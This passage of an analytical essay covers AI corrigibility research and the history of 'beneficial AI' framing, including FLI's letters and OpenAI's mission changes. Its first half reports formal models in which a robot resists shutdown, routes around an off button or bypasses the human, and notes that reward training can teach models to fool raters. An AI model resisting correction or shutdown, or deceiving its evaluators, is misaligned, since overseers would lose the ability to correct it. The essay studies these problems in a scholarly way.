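Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50 because θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programmer has flipped the sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the human's average outcome by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

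Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats an order to shut down as information about θ, and neither value of θ makes shutting down look attractive. If the designers hard-code obedience to the order, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but the losses return once the robot finds a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module rather than on a flawless model of human preferences. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's model hasn't failed, so it doesn't cover the case where people most need an off switch, which is when everything else has failed.

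MIRI's objection, "fully updated deference", applies even to a robot without bugs. A robot that is 70% sure has reason to ask, but it could keep watching people until it is 99.99% sure. In the example above, it would then defer only to somebody who errs less than once in 10,000 decisions. This does no harm if it has learned the right preferences, but if its way of learning leads to the wrong ones, people can no longer correct it. A robot that foresees this has reason to resist shutdown from the start, so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem, namely that a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch, consult them and then decide.

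The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability. Even then, he added, the machine might settle on a goal close enough to deliver 99.9% of the attainable value, probably far more than people could manage unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking questions when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values.

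The dispute is over whether anyone can write a starting distribution that leads to a close goal. Russell's figure of 99.9% does little to resolve it, because he defines a close goal by its good results. Yudkowsky has not proved that nobody can write such a distribution. He conceded that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences, which makes Russell's approach an improvement on writing them out by hand. But if the rule is wrong, the machine's uncertainty won't keep the off switch working.

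### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), another CHAI paper co-written by Russell, drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

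| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it sees modern code. The best strategy therefore includes bypassing the off switch, even though the person and the assistant are perfectly rational and want the same thing. Because the person gains from this, a machine can be beneficial by Russell's definition without always leaving the decision to people.

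More information doesn't reliably restore deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33 but makes the assistant wait less often. The assistant can always defer if it can report everything it sees. But when it has only a limited set of possible messages, Garber and colleagues found that adding one more can turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

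Designers could instead build respect for the switch into the machine's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of utility functions that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of this game. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires designers to specify what the machine should value, and Russell had hoped that uncertainty would reduce the need for that.

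### Whose preferences, and why preferences?

The basic assistance game has one human. With more than one, the machine has to compare their preferences. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ann and −6 to Bob. A machine that adds up preferences should take it. But if Bob's scale understates his preferences by half, his loss is −12 and the machine should not. The machine can't learn how to compare the two scales from behaviour alone. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists this as an open problem, along with what to do about people who want others to suffer and about goods, such as status, that one person can gain only at another's expense. Researchers have defined assistance games with several people, but the definition leaves open how much each person's preferences should count.

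Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to using preferences as the foundation for alignment, whether a machine serves one person or many people together. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a concrete reason, which is that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A machine could therefore score perfectly on a test of satisfied preferences by making people want things that are easy to provide, and the test would not distinguish this from real help. People also have wants at several levels, such as wanting a cigarette and wanting to quit, and a preference-based theory has to specify which of them counts.

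This objection is fundamental because the 2016 definition makes θ static. The basic game cannot represent a robot that alters the human's preferences, so its theorems can't rule one out. Russell accepts that preferences change and that machines must have no incentive to change them for their own convenience, but he describes this as an unsolved problem.

### A test in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built a game with about 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in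 training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and a search algorithm of the kind used for chess and Go to choose what to do based on those predictions.

In simulation, a model of a human builder placed or broke 245 blocks working alone. It needed 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house itself. The team also asked people to build the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with different helpers in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When somebody broke a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar mistakes elsewhere.

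This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a larger scale, and some evidence that such a machine accepts correction. It provides little evidence about control, because nobody tried to switch the assistant off and it had no reason to resist. One variant shows how easily the incentives can go wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could also reward it for keeping the person from building.

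They also proposed using assistance games to train language models. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding answers that human raters like, which can teach a model to fool the raters and does little to encourage it to ask what a user means. In the game, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests. Asking questions would help the assistant earn a reward, but fooling the user would not. The assistant could still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so the plan depends on how well the judge recognises what the user wanted.

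### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Russell and Tegmark, proposes a broader way of obtaining proofs. It calls for systems with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it won't. The paper argues that testing can't replace such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

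In 2024, producing the proofs looked like a serious obstacle, because proving even simple properties of software took scarce specialists a great deal of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this labour, and AI systems now write very long computer-checked proofs. A program of a few hundred lines can check such a proof, so people don't need to follow it themselves, but they still need to know that it proves the right thing.

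It is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The designers could require instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could come from an assistance game, with a proof that the machine is "provably beneficial" to the human. They admit that this requires assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data can't identify those preferences uniquely. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the earlier dispute, because a machine could run out of useful evidence while several different goals still fitted what it had seen.

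The world model can also be wrong. If it has at most a 0.1% chance of error at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees real-world safety with a probability of only about 37%. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates had mostly dismissed practical limits that engineers have understood for decades.

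Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets outsiders inspect and challenge those assumptions. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, added in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified.

These replies work best for narrow devices. One of the proposal's near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and much of its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences. Another example is a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans", but nobody has yet written a formula that covers everything people mean by that phrase.

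## Did the word "beneficial" soften the language of safety or bridge it with ethics?

Most people who took up the word "beneficial" wanted a name for an aim that many kinds of researchers could share, rather than for something to be proved mathematically. The word may have hidden the danger that worried FLI's founders, attracted people who would have avoided anything called AI safety, or linked safety research with ethics research.

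Each of these claims would require different evidence. If the word hid the danger, FLI's documents should be vague about it and readers should have missed it. If the word attracted people, the signatories should include researchers who rejected warnings about superintelligence. If it joined two fields, researchers from both should work together more than they did before 2015.

### What the letter left out

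The 2015 letter mentions "pitfalls", but the words risk, danger, safety and superintelligence appear nowhere in its four paragraphs. Somebody who read only the letter would have learned almost nothing about the worry that people could lose control of AI. The attached document discusses this worry plainly and at length, but only after several pages on jobs, liability and verification. Russell and colleagues took its bluntest language from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of AI, which raised the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences that "would threaten humanity".

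Anders Sandberg, a signatory and researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, admitted that the letter might seem an odd thing to sign: "who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, answered that engineers usually aim for "useful" systems, meaning systems that do a task well. A translation program can be useful in this sense even if it harms translators or people who rely on its mistakes. The opposite of "beneficial" was therefore indifference to consequences, which was common, rather than a wish to do harm. Sandberg also wrote that the most serious risks would come from very smart future systems, but that the research made sense even to people who didn't worry about superintelligence.

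If FLI chose the word "beneficial" to disguise its concern with safety, the disguise had failed with opponents within a year. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published a report that treated the campaign's supporters as Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the "beneficial-AI movement" wanted "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They also complained that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide possible risks to humanity to protect their funding.

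The word "beneficial" did not stop later researchers from naming the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its projects as ways of pursuing the 2015 priorities, but puts human survival in its title. The 2015 letter was softer than the beliefs of some people behind it, but they stated those beliefs openly elsewhere.

### Making the subject respectable

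The blogger Scott Alexander attended the 2017 Asilomar conference and described it as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, published on Slate Star Codex, recounts a story from a talk on "breaking the taboo". A postdoc studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

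Alexander thought the organisers had found a clever way around this embarrassment. They offered several days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. Prestigious researchers, some of them public sceptics about superintelligence, then heard other prestigious researchers call for an end to the taboo and receive applause. In his account, everyone left believing that everyone else approved of alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was also unimpressed by the agreement on the Asilomar principles, calling most of them "generic platitudes".

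The postdoc and the professor were already persuaded and needed only to know that others shared their interest, which a conference could show them. Alexander had already argued, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, while leading researchers had raised the issue from the beginning. If he was right, the mild wording mostly let people admit to concerns they already had.

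It also brought in people who didn't share those concerns. LeCun signed the 2015 letter, and so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. In 2016 Etzioni argued in an article that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. His evidence was a survey sent to 193 fellows of the AAAI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% of the answers put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the argument for preparing early didn't depend on a forecast of when such machines would arrive.

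Russell and Etzioni had signed the same letter less than two years earlier. This is good evidence both that the wording could unite people who disagreed about the danger and that a signature revealed little about the signer's beliefs. It doesn't prove that Etzioni would have refused to sign a letter about "AI safety". Testing that would have required sending researchers the same letter under different, randomly assigned titles and comparing the responses.

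In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2017) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute offers a theory of why wording might matter. He starts from the premise that a safe design helps only if developers use it. Governments and institutions can impose rules or offer incentives, which he calls extrinsic measures, but these work badly when people resent them. A constitutional ban on flag burning might lead to more flag burning in protest, whereas laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement. Baum therefore also wants intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build beneficial AI.

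Baum advises campaigners to choose messengers whom researchers respect, to frame beneficial designs in appealing terms and to make caring about society normal in the field. He also suggests stigmatizing AI that isn't beneficial, which is riskier because researchers who feel accused might react like the flag burners. FLI, which partly funded the paper, had already followed much of this advice by using a positive adjective and a list of famous signatories. Few people had studied how to promote beneficial AI, so Baum had to borrow many of his examples from other subjects, such as environmental protection. His paper gives reasons to expect soft wording to work but doesn't measure whether it did.

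Baum defines his subject as AI that is "safe and beneficial for society", then shortens this to "beneficial AI". The short form is harmless in the paper, which has just explained it, but readers who see it elsewhere may not know that it includes safety.

### Baum's proposal to reconcile two factions

By 2016, people worried about AI's effects on society were arguing about which effects mattered. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that fear of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including racism and sexism in algorithms. Baum (2016) replied that some work serves both sides. A drone that attacks terrorists should not kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades shares should not physically attack people. In both cases, engineers must stop a machine from causing harm as a side effect of its task.

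Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, whether they care about this decade or the distant future, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He recommends emphasising near-term problems because AI researchers and politicians find them easier to care about. Once researchers think about their work's effects on society, some may start to think about future generations too. Others will keep their habits until today's distant problems become urgent.

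He rewrote Crawford's passage to fit this approach. In his version, the distraction is pride in AI as an intellectual achievement, and the threat to humanity comes last, after discrimination, unsafe medical devices and military robots. His best evidence that the approach could work is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others about machines that cause unintended harm. It used near-term examples, and both factions praised it.

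But Crawford's complaint was about how attention and money are divided, and agreeing that AI should benefit society doesn't settle that. A grant for research on superintelligence still can't pay for an audit of a sentencing algorithm. Baum also didn't anticipate how easily a company could call itself a societalist. The leading AI developers all say they serve humanity, so his distinction no longer separates them from their critics.

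### Have the two fields come together?

The most detailed measurements come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues covering machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "corrigibility", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They then linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection.

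In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Judging by the separate figures for each field, about 47 in every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about 49 in 100 links would have crossed between fields.

The gap is real, but this method probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to fields by the terms in their papers, so two people who write about corrigibility together both look more like safety researchers. Just over half of the authors in the network had also used terms from both fields, which doesn't fit a strict division between them.

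Their other results suggest a smaller gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so part of the distance comes from ethics researchers being scattered. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller regard as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is not due to the divide.

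These data can't isolate the effect of the word "beneficial". They begin five years after the letter, so they have no baseline for collaboration before it. Even a longer series would mix the word's effect with those of large language models, new conferences and new funders. Researchers could instead compare how often the winners of FLI's 2015 grants and the unsuccessful applicants later published across both safety and ethics. But the winners received money as well as a label, and the reviewers may have picked people who were already inclined to collaborate.

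The results count against the strongest version of the bridging claim, because most collaboration still stays within one field. A newer organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, names both fields in its title, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

### Benefit and safety in company missions

AI companies adopted the word quickly. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Within weeks, Russell and Tegmark cited its billion-dollar funding as an investment in beneficial AI. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, now usually called the Partnership on AI. Google DeepMind's mission is to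 "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised "safe and beneficial AGI" and put "Broadly distributed benefits" and "Long-term safety" under separate headings. The mission statement on its tax forms developed differently. American charities must describe their mission on a public form each year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

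| Tax year | Promise of benefit | Promise of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus the word "safely" |
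| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None |

OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement and kept "benefits". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that "safely" had been in every previous filing, but the list in the same article shows it only for 2022 and 2023. The more important loss is the promise of "safe AI technology", which had appeared in some form since 2016. Further down, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes a new safety and security committee.

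The difference between "beneficial" and "safe" matters because a company can call a product beneficial if its benefits outweigh its harms. Suppose a medical chatbot gives useful advice to ten million people and fatal advice to a hundred. Its owner could argue that humanity is better off, but would struggle to call the chatbot safe. A company can also use promised benefits to justify haste, since every delay postpones them. The largest benefits may be so far off that nobody can check them.

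Safety alone would be an inadequate mission, because a company could fulfil it by building nothing. "All of humanity" also adds a requirement of fair distribution that "safely" lacks. The shorter mission still excludes the worst outcomes, because an AGI that escaped control and killed people would not benefit everyone, but it gives much less protection against serious harm to a small number of people.

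OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that the company rephrased its mission in 2019 "to serve the same goal". It planned to achieve that goal mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and sharing the gains widely. The sentence on the 2024 form was therefore several years old, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wrote it for its 2025 conversion into a more conventional for-profit business. But the company put only the promise of benefit in the mission line and left out the plan that mentioned safety.

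Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, argues in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that omitting safety from OpenAI's mission will make it hard to hold its boards accountable for safety. Ebrahim notes that the conditions attached to the conversion require the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, and not financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This safeguard is weaker because the mission doesn't mention safety. A committee of the non-profit's board may be able to halt a product's release, which is a better protection because it depends less on the mission's wording. However, all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would largely be supervising themselves.

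OpenAI still discusses safety in other documents. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* lists "building safe and aligned systems" among the restructured organisation's tasks, and OpenAI's *Our principles* calls for more work on alignment. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares these principles with the 2018 charter and finds that the emphasis has moved from safety and long-term risk towards prosperity and social change. OpenAI now treats safety as part of how it intends to achieve its purpose, which is benefit.

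### FLI's change of language

FLI's own language became blunter over the same period. Seven months after its pause letter of March 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter asking for AI licensing in the United States. Its title referred to "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats", so FLI was now appealing to the two factions by naming the concerns of each.

The signatories of FLI's 2015 open letter only "recommended" more research. FLI's 2025 statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 both call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support. FLI introduces the declaration as a choice between replacing people in more and more roles and using trustworthy AI to extend what they can do.

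The 2025 statement has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. This doesn't show that blunt wording would have worked better from the start. FLI wrote the letter mainly for researchers, years before the public began using chatbots, and addressed the statement to everybody.

FLI's change of position is a stronger reason to think the soft approach failed. Russell and Tegmark had insisted in 2015 that their movement didn't want to slow AI research, but ten years later Tegmark's organisation, FLI, was trying to prohibit part of it. Meanwhile, the companies it opposed had written "benefit" into their missions. But the taboo Alexander described had largely gone, so FLI had less need for a word nobody could object to. AI had also become far more capable, which would have been a reason to ask for stricter measures whatever the earlier wording had achieved.

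Baum's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measures explains how the word "beneficial" could succeed with researchers and still leave FLI needing a ban. The word appealed to what individual researchers wanted, but their wishes couldn't remove the competitive pressure on their employers. A ban acts on the employers directly. By Baum's argument, it would also work better if the researchers it restricted accepted the reasons for it, and some of them may first have taken those reasons seriously at a conference on beneficial AI.
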